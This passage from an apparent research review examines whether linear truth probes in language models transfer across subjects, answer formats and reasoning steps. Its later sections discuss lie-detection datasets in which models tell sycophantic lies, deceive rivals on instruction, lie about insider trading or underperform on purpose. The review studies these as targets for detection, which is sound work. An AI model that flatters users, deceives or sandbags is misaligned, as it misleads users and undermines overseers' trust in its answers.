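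Their results across subjects are more impressive. They trained probes on simple statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, then applied them to Llama-3.1-8B as it processed answers to exam questions in 57 academic subjects. These probes generally ranked right answers above wrong ones better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves. If each subject had its own truth direction, we would expect the probes trained on the exam questions to do better, since they had seen the relevant subjects. The simple statements may have been better training data because the model knew nearly all of the facts. Hard exam questions are labeled by what is actually true, which may differ from what an 8-billion-parameter model represents as true.

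The same probes were only modestly useful for filtering out false answers. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each trivia question 20 times, 55% of all its answers were correct, compared with 64% of those that a probe judged true.

Bao and colleagues also checked whether the probes could be creating the pattern themselves. They replaced Llama-3.1-8B's weights with random numbers and trained the same probes on statements about animals. The AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 in the trained model. The probes were therefore detecting something the model had learned, although this control doesn't show that it was truth.

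### What the wording alone can explain

To see how much of this transfer shared wording could explain, Garg trained classifiers on nothing but the words and short strings of letters in each statement. The classifiers had no access to a language model, so they couldn't know where Oslo is. For the datasets of Marks and Tegmark, their accuracy compares with the published probes (the difference-of-averages kind) as follows:

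| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, LLaMA-2-13B | Probe, LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and their negations | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "Larger than" | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

The top two rows are the best evidence here that a truth direction carries over from one subject to another. The probes are almost perfect even though wording gives no help. Plausibility can't easily explain the second row either, because the true negated translations tend to be less probable than the false ones.

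In the bottom row, the probes fail even though the subject stays the same. A classifier trained only on "larger than" sentences can learn that those ending in a small number tend to be true. It is then wrong about every "smaller than" sentence, where the opposite holds. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model does almost as badly, so it may have learned the same cue or an equivalent one, such as whether the first number exceeds the second. Within the "larger than" set, a classifier can reach 99% accuracy from wording alone, so a high score there is no evidence that a probe detects truth.

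The third row complicates the idea that larger models have more consistent directions. The probe transferred from cities to negated cities fairly well in the 13-billion-parameter model but did worse than chance in the 70-billion-parameter one. This doesn't directly contradict Bao and colleagues, who tested a newer 70-billion-parameter model, chose layers differently and scored rankings instead of accuracy. But size alone evidently doesn't guarantee transfer, so training the probe on statements together with their opposites is safer than relying on model size.

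Wording baselines also can't rule out that a probe detects some property other than truth that the model computes from its own knowledge. A true statement about a capital city is also widely believed, easy to verify and uncontroversial. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their datasets can't separate truth from these properties, and Bao and colleagues suspect that their probes capture an overlap between fact and accepted belief. A probe that tracks accepted belief would fail on popular myths, so good transfer among uncontroversial subjects is weak evidence that a probe will work on controversial ones.

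Trivial formatting choices also affect the results. Vicidomini read activations at the end of each sentence, with and without a final full stop. When the full stop is included, the last token is the same in every sentence, so any difference in activations must come from earlier in the text. Otherwise the last token is the answer itself, such as "star" or "planet", and the probe can partly pick up on which word it is. Dropping the full stop shrank the average gap between a full linear probe and a single direction from 0.094 to 0.016, which made truth look much more one-dimensional.

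Text before a statement can also change the truth direction. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, in *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), compared truth directions with and without added context in four models. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in early layers and converged in middle layers, so the choice of layer affects how well a probe works when context is added.

Even without such changes, one direction may not work equally well for all subjects. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, Vicidomini's single direction had an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.989 for a full probe. On a mixture of obscure facts and TruthfulQA questions, the single direction scored 0.638 and the full probe 0.841. The gap was only 0.062 on the obscure facts alone, so the larger gap on the mixture is probably due to its variety and not just its difficulty. This suggests the best direction differs somewhat between types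 of material, even if the directions overlap enough for probes to transfer.

### Why one direction might form at all

Base models aren't trained to label sentences as true or false, so it isn't obvious why they would represent truth along a line. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that this representation helps models predict text. If true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones, then a model that detects an error can adjust its predictions of what follows. For instance, "the Earth is flat" becomes a more likely continuation after a claim that the moon landing was a hoax.

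They tested the idea with tiny transformers trained on artificial sequences of four tokens: a subject, its attribute, another subject and its attribute. An example in words would be "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that knows the facts can use the first attribute to work out which kind of sequence it is reading. When there are many possible attributes, the benefit for predicting the final token is

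loss without tracking truth − loss with tracking truth = H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Tracking truth saves at most one bit per sequence, when half of the sequences are true, and only about 0.08 bits when 99% are true. The models learned to track truth even in the 99% case, but slowly. They memorised the facts within about 1,000 batches of training, whereas a truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

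This results from a comparison between predicted and actual attributes. When the model processes a subject, it adds a vector for the attribute it predicts, and when it processes the actual attribute, it subtracts that attribute's vector. If the attributes match, as in a true sequence, the vectors largely cancel and leave a shorter activation vector than a mismatch does. Transformers then rescale activation vectors to a standard length, which magnifies what remains in the true sequences. This makes the model more confident about the next attribute and places true and false sequences on opposite sides of a flat boundary that a linear probe can find. Linear probes performed at chance before the rescaling.

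The evidence that real text has the required pattern is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked each event as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2% of the events were marked as not having happened, and two events from the same article were both marked this way about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike didn't go ahead would count as "false", so the figures may reflect clustering of denials rather than falsehoods.

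The theory also leaves open how general the direction should be. It predicts one direction for all subjects if an error about geography makes errors about history more likely in the same document, for example because some writers are careless about everything. If writers are instead reliable on some subjects and unreliable on others, a model would predict text better by tracking truth separately for each subject. Ravfogel and colleagues left transfer between types of fact to future work. Their experiments with natural sentences trained each model on one type at a time, such as where people work.

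They also tested this prediction in Llama-3-8B, using sentences about which languages people speak. Putting two false sentences instead of two true ones before a new sentence cut the probability of the correct answer by a factor of about 4.5. Steering the activations towards the average for true sentences tended to raise that probability, even after false sentences. But the false sentences were also about languages, so the experiment doesn't show whether errors about one subject would make the model more likely to produce errors about another.

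## Is the boundary the subject, or the kind of work an answer requires?

Probes have transferred best between short statements that a model can check by recalling a fact or comparing two numbers. They transfer much less well between question-answering tasks, especially between recalling facts and doing arithmetic. This is the best evidence that a model's reliability is specific to each domain. But such tasks usually differ in subject, format and number of reasoning steps at once, so a failure to transfer doesn't show which difference matters.

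### Seven question sets with different directions

Azizian and colleagues tested three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini, on seven question sets. TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA cover general knowledge, SQuAD contains questions about supplied passages, and BioASQ covers biology. SVAMP contains simple arithmetic word problems, and GSM8K contains harder ones. For each set, they trained a linear probe to predict whether the model's own answer was right, then tested the probe on the other six.

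The probes transferred among the three general-knowledge sets, but mostly not to or from biology and mathematics. The directions for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a cosine similarity above 0.7, while most other pairs were below 0.5. Pairs with more similar directions tended to transfer better, although similarity explained only about a third of the variation in transfer (R² = 0.35).

They also trained sparse probes, which use only some of the 3,584 numbers in Qwen's activation vector because a penalty during training drives most of their weights to exactly zero. For most pairs of tasks, the numbers the two probes used overlapped by less than 15%, compared with more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

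This low overlap is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than it looks, because when several features carry the same information, a sparse classifier may pick any of them. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, retrained sparse classifiers on the same domain with different random seeds, and the selected features overlapped by only 47% on average.

Training on many tasks at once does not solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues found that probes trained on six of the sets did substantially worse on the seventh than a probe trained on the seventh itself. A more elaborate detector, which chose among 16 small neural networks depending on the input, did no better than a linear probe. They then used labelled answers from the seventh set to find the weighted sum of the six finished probes that worked best on it. This also fell short, so part of each task's direction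 must be something that no weighted sum of the other six can reproduce.

That result shows that each task has something of its own, but the tasks could still have something in common. Suppose that the direction for task i is g + sᵢ, where g is a shared component of length 1 and sᵢ is a component of length 2 that belongs to that task alone. If all these components are perpendicular to one another, then

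cosine between two tasks = 1 / (√5 · √5) = 0.20

cosine between the best sum of six tasks and a seventh = 6 / (√60 · √5) ≈ 0.35

All seven directions contain the same truth component, but any two are nearly perpendicular, and no combination of six closely approximates the seventh. Cosine similarity also treats all directions alike, although activations vary much more along some than others. Weighting the similarity by that variation can change how similar two directions appear.

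Azizian and colleagues also argue, less convincingly, that the directions are perpendicular because a probe trained on all seven sets together did about as well as the sum of seven separately trained probes. They reason that overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. But directions that share a component reinforce each other when added, and only opposed directions would interfere.

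Whatever the explanation, the practical problem is large. Thresholds were meant to keep probes from accepting more than 30% of wrong answers on an unseen task. Ordinary probes accepted 34% on average, but in a fifth of the tests they accepted 69% or more. A more cautious method designed for new tasks lowered the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers.

### Recall transfers to recall

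Other experiments have found the same division between recall and calculation. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad and colleagues trained probes on ten datasets with four models, reading activations at the tokens that contain the answer, such as a city's name in the middle of a long sentence. The probes transferred mainly between datasets that call for the same skill, such as factual recall or common-sense reasoning, and the researchers concluded that truthfulness is "skill-specific".

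However, in most cases where a probe appeared to transfer, it did no better than the probabilities the model assigned to its own answers. A probe that only detects low confidence would transfer wherever the model's confidence helps predict whether its answers are correct, even without a shared representation of truth. There was also an unexplained asymmetry in transfer between TriviaQA and mathematics. If transfer depended only on sharing a skill, it should be about equally good in both directions.

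The division appears even before the model starts to write its answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations taken after a model had processed a question to predict whether its answer would be right. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, probes trained on trivia also worked on a range of other knowledge questions but faltered on questions that required mathematical reasoning.

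These probes are applied before the model answers, so they can't be judging whether the answer is true. They may be detecting whether the model recognises the people or places in the question. If so, they should work on most recall questions, whatever the subject, but not on arithmetic, where a model can interpret the question correctly and still make a mistake partway through the calculation. The boundary between recall and mathematics may therefore partly reflect different causes of error instead of different representations of truth.

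Arithmetic also stands apart from other kinds of reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested probes on 25 reasoning tasks. The probes told failed states apart from recovering ones as a model reasoned step by step, which isn't the same as telling true from false. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes transferred between tasks of the same reasoning type with an average AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.65 between tasks of different types. Probes trained on arithmetic scored only 0.55 to 0.60 on the other types. Still, transfer was above chance for 587 of the 600 pairs of tasks in each of the two models tested, so differences in reasoning type reduced transfer but rarely prevented it.

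The boundaries are also sharper in some models than in others. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) moved correctness probes among three datasets without retraining them. In a Llama model, the probes kept 81% of their advantage over always guessing the more common label. In a Gemma and a Qwen model, they lost all of it, even though the Gemma probes had worked well on the datasets they were trained on.

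### When a subject is also a format

Vaddi and Vaddi compared subjects directly. They studied "hallucination neurons", a small fraction of the units inside a model's layers whose activity predicts wrong answers. Earlier researchers had found these neurons using general-knowledge questions. Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers on neuron activity in six domains, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and tested each classifier on all six domains. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains.

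They conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons. But their six domains also set the models very different tasks:

| Domain | What the model had to do | AUROC within the domain |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Answer trivia questions | 0.861 |
| Law | Pick the correct holding of a court case | 0.796 |
| Finance | Classify the sentiment of financial text | 0.811 |
| Science | Answer school science questions | 0.802 |
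| Morality | Judge everyday behaviour | 0.846 |
| Code | Say whether a program has a security flaw | 0.585 |

A model that labels a neutral sentence about quarterly earnings as positive has made a mistake, but it hasn't stated a false fact about finance. There is little reason to expect a detector for this mistake to also detect invented trivia, even if the model represented facts about finance and trivia in the same way. The classifiers for code barely worked on code itself, so they had little to transfer to other domains.

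The classifiers clearly transferred only between law and science, with average scores of 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains involve structured logical reasoning, and that the kind of reasoning may matter more than the subject. That would fit the other evidence, but both sets of questions were also multiple-choice, so the classifiers might have learned how the model's neurons behave when it is unsure which option to pick.

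Some classifiers did much worse than chance. In one model, a classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral judgements. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret this as a sign that neurons associated with errors in one domain are associated with correct answers in another. Both tasks have only two possible answers, so a simpler explanation may be that the classifier detects which one the model gave. If the model is usually wrong when it answers "yes" about code but usually right when it answers "yes" about morals, a classifier trained on code would treat "yes" as a sign of error and rank the moral judgements in reverse. Some test sets were also very small, with as few as 26 examples.

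It is also unclear whether these neurons cause errors. Switching them off changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

Another experiment shows how hard it is to separate a kind of reasoning from the dataset used to test it. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-14B problems in deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (abduction means finding the best explanation for an observation). A probe identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. But each kind of problem came from its own benchmark, so the probe could have been identifying the benchmark.

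The experiment by Sahoo and colleagues can't show whether the probe detected format or the kind of reasoning. They concluded that it detected only format, because its accuracy fell to chance after they removed whatever could be predicted from the benchmark's identity and a few other features. But the benchmark and the kind of reasoning are the same label in their data, so removing one also removes the other. The results of Azizian and colleagues are similarly ambiguous, because most of their question sets formed separate clusters in a plot of the activations, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small by comparison.

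### Changing the work while keeping the subject

Poulis and colleagues avoided some of this ambiguity by building nine tasks of increasing difficulty. Six of them use the same facts, the locations of cities, so a model that knows enough for the easiest task knows enough for the hardest. The remaining three are arithmetic. These examples follow the same patterns:

| Task | What the model must do | Example |
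|---|---|---|
| F0 | Recall one fact | Rome is in Italy |
| F1 | Recall one fact and handle "not" | Rome is not in Peru |
| F2 | Check two facts | Rome is in Italy and Lima is in Peru |
| F3 | Check a count over two cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Milan |
| F4 | Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy: Rome, Lima, Milan, Oslo, Cairo |
| F5 | Make two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of these are in Italy and 1 in Peru: Rome, Lima, Milan, Oslo, Cairo, Lyon |
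| A1 | Do one operation | 12 + 30 = 42 |
| A2 | Do two operations | (12 + 30) − 5 = 37 |
| A3 | Do three operations | (12 + 30) / (9 − 3) = 7 |

They trained a probe on each task at every layer, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. For F0 to F3, the probes became almost perfect in the early to middle layers. For arithmetic and for F4 and F5, the probes could detect truth only in much later layers. We would expect this if the model has to compute intermediate results before it can determine whether the whole statement is true. F3 probably belongs with the easier tasks because the model can check whether both cities are in Italy without counting.

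However, a probe can score highly in an early layer without detecting truth. Probes trained on F0 were nearly perfect on F0 from layer 4, but between layers 4 and 10 their AUROC on F1 was close to 0, meaning that they ranked almost all the negated sentences in reverse. By the middle layers, probes trained on the same sentences ranked the negated ones correctly.

The balance between the two truth directions that Bürger and colleagues described changes across the model's layers. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, the general direction explained more and the polarity-sensitive direction was fading. The two-direction structure may therefore be a stage in the model's processing, and researchers who read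 the same model at different layers could reach opposite conclusions about whether its truth direction is general.

Choosing a later layer doesn't solve the problem of counting. At layer 25, probes trained on F0 worked well on F1 and F2 but much worse on F4 and F5. Even a probe trained on F3, which has nearly the same wording as F4, scored only 0.57 on F4, while a probe trained on F4 itself scored 0.82. Poulis and colleagues then varied the length of the list. Scores dropped when the list reached three cities and fell very little more at four or five, so the difficulty seems to begin where the task changes from checking to counting. In arithmetic, probes trained on one operation similarly did much worse on two and worse still on three, and probes trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. The limit on counting appeared in all four models tested.

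The score of 0.82 shows that Llama's activations contain some information about whether the counts are right, and that a probe trained on F3 mostly misses it. But 0.82 is well below the nearly perfect scores on F0 to F3. The model reads each statement once and can't write down a running total, so it may often not have worked out the count by the final full stop. Poulis and colleagues didn't test whether the models could judge these statements correctly when asked, so it's unclear how much of the failure this explains.

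They also acknowledge that statements get longer as the tasks get harder. Going from F3 to F4 adds three cities as well as a count, and length alone might move the activations to a region where the old direction no longer works. Their largest model had 9 billion parameters, and none of the models was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before answering. Once a model has written "Rome and Milan, so two", giving the count is much closer to recall.

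### Asking the model to judge

Most truth probes read a model's activations while it processes a bare statement, without being asked to evaluate it. Poulis and colleagues compared this with putting "Is the following correct?" before the statement and "Answer:" after it. For simple facts about cities, the truth directions found with the question were almost perpendicular to those found without it. Different wordings of the request, such as asking whether the statement was true or false, produced similar directions.

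Asking for a judgement also improved some kinds of transfer. Without the request, probes trained on arithmetic with two operations transferred weakly to facts about cities, but with it they reached an average AUROC of 0.96. Replacing the request with a meaningless sentence of the same length brought no such improvement, so the extra words alone don't explain the effect. But the request didn't help probes transfer to the harder counting tasks. In the Gemma models, it mainly improved transfer from counting to simple facts.

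One interpretation is that the model computes a shared true-or-false signal across kinds of statement when it has to judge them, and that otherwise a probe picks up features specific to each kind. If so, probing statements without asking for a judgment would underestimate how general the model's representation of truth is.

The effect of wording is also a useful standard for judging low similarity between tasks. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions for a different concept, whether a model is being evaluated. Two directions built from the same prompt wording but different items had a cosine of 0.9995. With different wordings of the same contrast, the cosine fell to 0.37. Most of the cosines Azizian and colleagues found between tasks were below 0.5, but their tasks differed greatly in wording as well as in subject, and rewording alone can apparently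 lower the similarity that far.

### Right answers and believed answers

Another problem with probes trained to predict correctness is that their labels follow what is true rather than what the model represents as true. If a model has more mistaken beliefs in one domain than in another, the labels will match its representations less often in that domain, and a probe may fail to transfer between the two for that reason alone.

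Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, separated the two using mathematics problems and questions about the casts of films. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered each question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, then asked the model whether it believed each of the selected answers was correct. This gives four groups of answers:

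| | Model endorses the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | A | B |
| Answer is wrong | C | D |

An ordinary correctness probe mostly learns the difference between A and D, because models usually endorse right answers and reject wrong ones. Writing each letter for the average activation of its group, Lu instead calculated two directions:

- self-judgement = [(A − B) + (C − D)] / 2
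- correctness = [(A − C) + (B − D)] / 2

The first compares endorsed with rejected answers while holding correctness fixed, and the second compares correct with incorrect answers while holding endorsement fixed. Lu tested both in the other domain using only groups B and C, where correctness and the model's opinion conflict.

The self-judgement direction transferred better than chance from mathematics to films and from films to mathematics in all four models. The correctness direction scored below chance in every case, so it tended to rank wrong answers that the model judged correct above right answers that it judged incorrect. Even a direction calculated from correctness labels alone followed the model's judgements when they conflicted with the labels.

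So these probes mainly transferred between domains by detecting whether the model treats its own answer as true. This limits their use for detecting ignorance, because they will miss the errors that the model treats as true. But the case for a general representation of truth is stronger than the results of Azizian and colleagues suggest. Such a representation should track what the model treats as true, and something of that kind transferred between recall and arithmetic here.

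It's less clear how far this applies to ordinary answers. Lu kept only answers that the model judged, yes or no, with at least 70% confidence, and only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. The signal that transfers could also be general confidence or approval. It matches the model's answer to a question about belief, but that doesn't show that it would distinguish a sincere statement from a lie.

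### Separating subject, format and reasoning steps

The cleanest test of subject would keep the format and the number of steps the same. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, came fairly close. They took 50 multiple-choice questions from a school science test and put each possible answer into the same question-and-answer template. They calculated a difference-of-averages direction and used it to choose answers on other tests by picking the option furthest along it. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with picking the answer that the model considers most probable:

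| Tested on | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Common misconceptions | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| Sentence completion | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |

Biology, which was isolated in Azizian and colleagues' experiments, gained about 20 points in two of the three models. World history gained more than chemistry in all three, although chemistry is much closer in subject to school science. Perhaps more of the chemistry questions require calculation. Closeness of subject predicts these results poorly.

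The failure on sentence completion is less informative, because the model has to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and that continuation isn't true in the way a scientific fact is. Even when Armstrong and colleagues calculated the direction from sentence-completion questions, the method produced a gain on that test in only one of the three models.

The results for common misconceptions, from TruthfulQA, are harder to explain. A direction calculated from those questions raised accuracy by 38 to 45 points in these models, far more than the science direction did, even though both tests are multiple-choice and neither obviously needs several steps. Popular myths may be a real exception, because the answer most common in the model's training data is often false. Or the TruthfulQA direction may partly detect the style of answers that correct a myth. This second explanation is plausible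 because the gains are so large for models with one or two billion parameters.

These experiments also show that nearly perpendicular directions can transfer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the science direction produced the 20-point gain on biology. The biology direction brought no gain, probably because it was calculated from only 10 to 30 questions. An estimate that noisy will be nearly perpendicular to almost any other direction in a space of 1,536 dimensions. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), a probe related to a model's checking of its own answers scored 0.934 when moved from a task about whether one sentence follows from another to trivia questions, although the directions for the two tasks had a cosine of only 0.13. It scored 0.587 when moved from trivia to the sentence task.

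Changing the format can prevent transfer even when the task is still recall. Armstrong and colleagues used the science direction to choose among five answers that a model had written freely to each trivia question. This gave 35.3% accuracy, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. They attribute the result to the difference between short options and longer written answers, but they didn't test whether a direction calculated from written answers would do better. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a similar failure. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on HaluEval, a dataset that combines questions, passages and answers, while probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99.

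Poulis and colleagues report the result that bears most directly on subject. A probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities, without any request for a judgement. The sums and the statements differ in subject and share hardly any wording. Yet this probe transferred far better than one trained on counting two cities and tested on counting five, where the subject and most of the wording stayed the same.

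Subject is therefore the least likely of the three to be the main boundary, at least for uncontroversial facts. The effects of format and the number of reasoning steps are much harder to separate. The number of steps seems to matter in the city tasks, but the statements that required more steps were also longer. Format seems to matter in the trivia experiment, but judging a long written answer may also take more work than judging a short one.

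Researchers could separate the effects of subject, number of steps and format by varying each independently. They could write one-step and multi-step questions about geography, chemistry and law, and present each as a statement, a multiple-choice question and a request for a written answer, with filler text to keep the lengths equal. If the number of steps is the boundary, a probe trained on one-step geography statements should work on one-step legal questions in every format but fail on multi-step geography questions. If format is the boundary, the probe should work on statements about all three subjects, however many steps they take, but fail on written answers about geography. Researchers would also need to record whether the model can answer each question, since the probe might fail on multi-step questions only because the model hadn't worked out the answer.

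## When a probe fails to transfer, is there no general direction or was it not found?

When a probe fails on a new task, the model may have no truth direction that works on both the training task and the new one, or it may have one but the probe learned a different direction because of its training data. The second explanation is sometimes right. Bürger and colleagues, for example, found a direction that works on both affirmative and negated sentences by training on both.

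Jayabahu found an even clearer case in one version of the game with allies and rivals. Llama-3.1-8B had no special training to deceive. Jayabahu told it to deceive rivals, using 15 wordings of the instruction. For one wording, Jayabahu compared a probe fitted to ally conversations under that wording with one fitted under a reference wording. Both were perfectly accurate on new ally conversations, but on the same rival conversations the first had an AUROC of 0.080 and the second 0.986. No one could have told from the ally conversations which probe would work on rivals. Both probes were applied to the same activations, so the failure came from the first probe, not the model.

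According to the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis of Ying and colleagues, a model's activations contain truth directions of every degree of generality. Some work in all domains, some in several and some in only one, and a probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of them. If this is right, a general direction may exist even when a probe fails to transfer, because the probe may have missed it. Domain-specific directions may also exist when a probe does transfer.

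### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

To test the hypothesis, Ying and colleagues first assembled statements of five kinds:

| Kind of truth | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes |
| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
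| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements of each of the first four kinds, half of them true. It produced the false ones by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information, and the researchers removed poor or ambiguous items by hand. The 4,000 ethical examples came from an existing dataset. The researchers presented each of Gemini's statements as the assistant's reply to a request for a fact and averaged the activations over the reply. The model being probed didn't write these statements, so the probes learned to recognise false content rather than a decision to lie.

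The sycophantic lies, by contrast, are the model's own answers. The researchers first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science, medicine and mathematics without context, and took its answers as its beliefs. They then repeated the questions with a short biography of a user who claims relevant expertise and prefers a particular answer. Llama-3.3-70B, the main model tested, had a sycophancy rate of 8.5%. The researchers paired each switch to the user's answer with a case in which the same user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed just by detecting agreement.

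The last new dataset, which they call "expectation-inverted", uses statements from Azaria and Mitchell. The prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. A true statement now goes against what the user asked for, so Ying and colleagues label it a lie:

| Request | Statement | Label |
|---|---|---|
| State a fact | True | Honest |
| State a fact | False | Lie |
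| Pretend to be dishonest | True | Lie |
| Pretend to be dishonest | False | Honest |

All the probes scored above 0.95 on new examples from their own domain. Probes trained on any of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four, and on some of the three older benchmarks, in which models lie about insider trading, underperform on purpose or play a deceptive role. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, and probes trained on either of these failed on the five kinds of truth. A probe trained on all ten datasets together, however, did about as well on each as the best probe trained on only one.

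A probe can fail on the expectation-inverted set even if it detects truth perfectly. Such a probe would score 0, because the set's labels are the reverse of the truth, while one that tracked whether the model was doing as asked would score 1 both here and on the plain statements. The actual score of 0.55 suggests a mixture of the two. A probe trained on the inverted set scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which becomes 0.72 with the sign flipped, so it had partly learned to detect truth with the labels reversed. If a lie is a statement that the model represents as false, the true statements in this set aren't lies.

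The sycophantic set is a better test of lying, but a model that changes its answer after hearing from a physics professor may be either flattering the professor or treating the professor's opinion as evidence. Llama switched less often when it was more confident in its original answer, which fits both explanations. If it was sometimes persuaded, a truth probe should sometimes rate the new answer as true. Ying and colleagues got much the same results when they kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, but an expert can also persuade a model that its correct answer is wrong.

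### Comparing directions where the data vary

The ordinary cosine between two probes does not account for how much the activations vary along each direction. Each Llama-3.3-70B activation vector has 8,192 numbers, but the data in these experiments varied mainly along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly along the remaining directions and still classify every statement the same way.

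Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the comparison by the covariance matrix Σ of the test data. This matrix records how much the activations vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_A·Σw_B) / √[(w_A·Σw_A)(w_B·Σw_B)]

The probes w_A = (1, 1) and w_B = (1, −1) have a dot product of 1 − 1 = 0, so their ordinary cosine is 0. If the test data have a variance of 9 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no covariance, the numerator of the Mahalanobis cosine is 9 × 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 × (−1) = 8. Each term under the square root is 9 + 1 = 10, so the denominator is √(10 × 10) = 10 and the Mahalanobis cosine is 0.8. It is high because the probes differ only in the second dimension, which accounts for only a tenth of the variance in each probe's scores.

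This cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Across pairs of datasets, it explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. A probe trained on definitional truths reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones, even though ordinary cosines were near zero for most pairs.

The near-perfect fit is less surprising than it looks. If the probe trained on the target domain is nearly perfect, correlating with its scores is nearly the same as correlating with the right answers. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, worked out the mathematics. Let s be the gap between a probe's average scores for true and false statements, divided by the spread of its scores within each group. With equal numbers of true and false statements and bell-shaped scores,

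AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

cos_Σ ≈ s / √(4 + s²)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and the second formula holds when the target domain's own probe separates true from false very well. Both quantities level off as s grows, at similar rates:

| s | AUROC | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The relationship between the two is therefore nearly linear. The same relationship held across 24 datasets that also covered subjects such as gender classification, with an R² of at least 0.93 in every condition, so it applies to linear probes in general, not just to those for truth. It fits less well for the difference-of-averages probes common in this field (0.79). Calculating the cosine also requires labelled examples from the target domain, so it can explain why a probe failed there but can't predict the failure beforehand.

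Still, the result weakens one argument for separate truth directions. Azizian and colleagues took low ordinary cosines between tasks as a sign that each task has its own direction, but these cosines can be near zero even when probes agree on almost everything. A better measure of similarity doesn't improve the probes, though, and those trained on trivia still did badly on arithmetic.

### Removing directions one at a time

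Training on everything can find a direction that works everywhere. Finding one that works in a single domain is harder, because a probe trained on that domain will also pick up whatever it shares with others. Ying and colleagues dealt with this by removing the shared directions first. They adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from *Null It Out* (2020), which repeatedly trains a classifier and then deletes the direction it used. Deleting a direction w from an activation vector x means subtracting the part of x that lies along it:

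x′ = x − [(w·x)/(w·w)] w

Their version, Stratified INLP, has these steps:

1. Train a probe on all domains together.
2. Delete its direction from every activation vector, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat. The resulting directions are all perpendicular to one another.
3. Do the same for smaller groups of domains, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth, to remove what only those domains share.
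4. Train probes on each domain separately, using what is left.

The first direction from step 1 was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on insider trading, with the other domains in between. The next four directions also did well across all domains. After the researchers removed the shared directions, the probes from step 4 were still accurate on their own domain, but most were close to chance on the others. By this test, the model has both general and specific directions.

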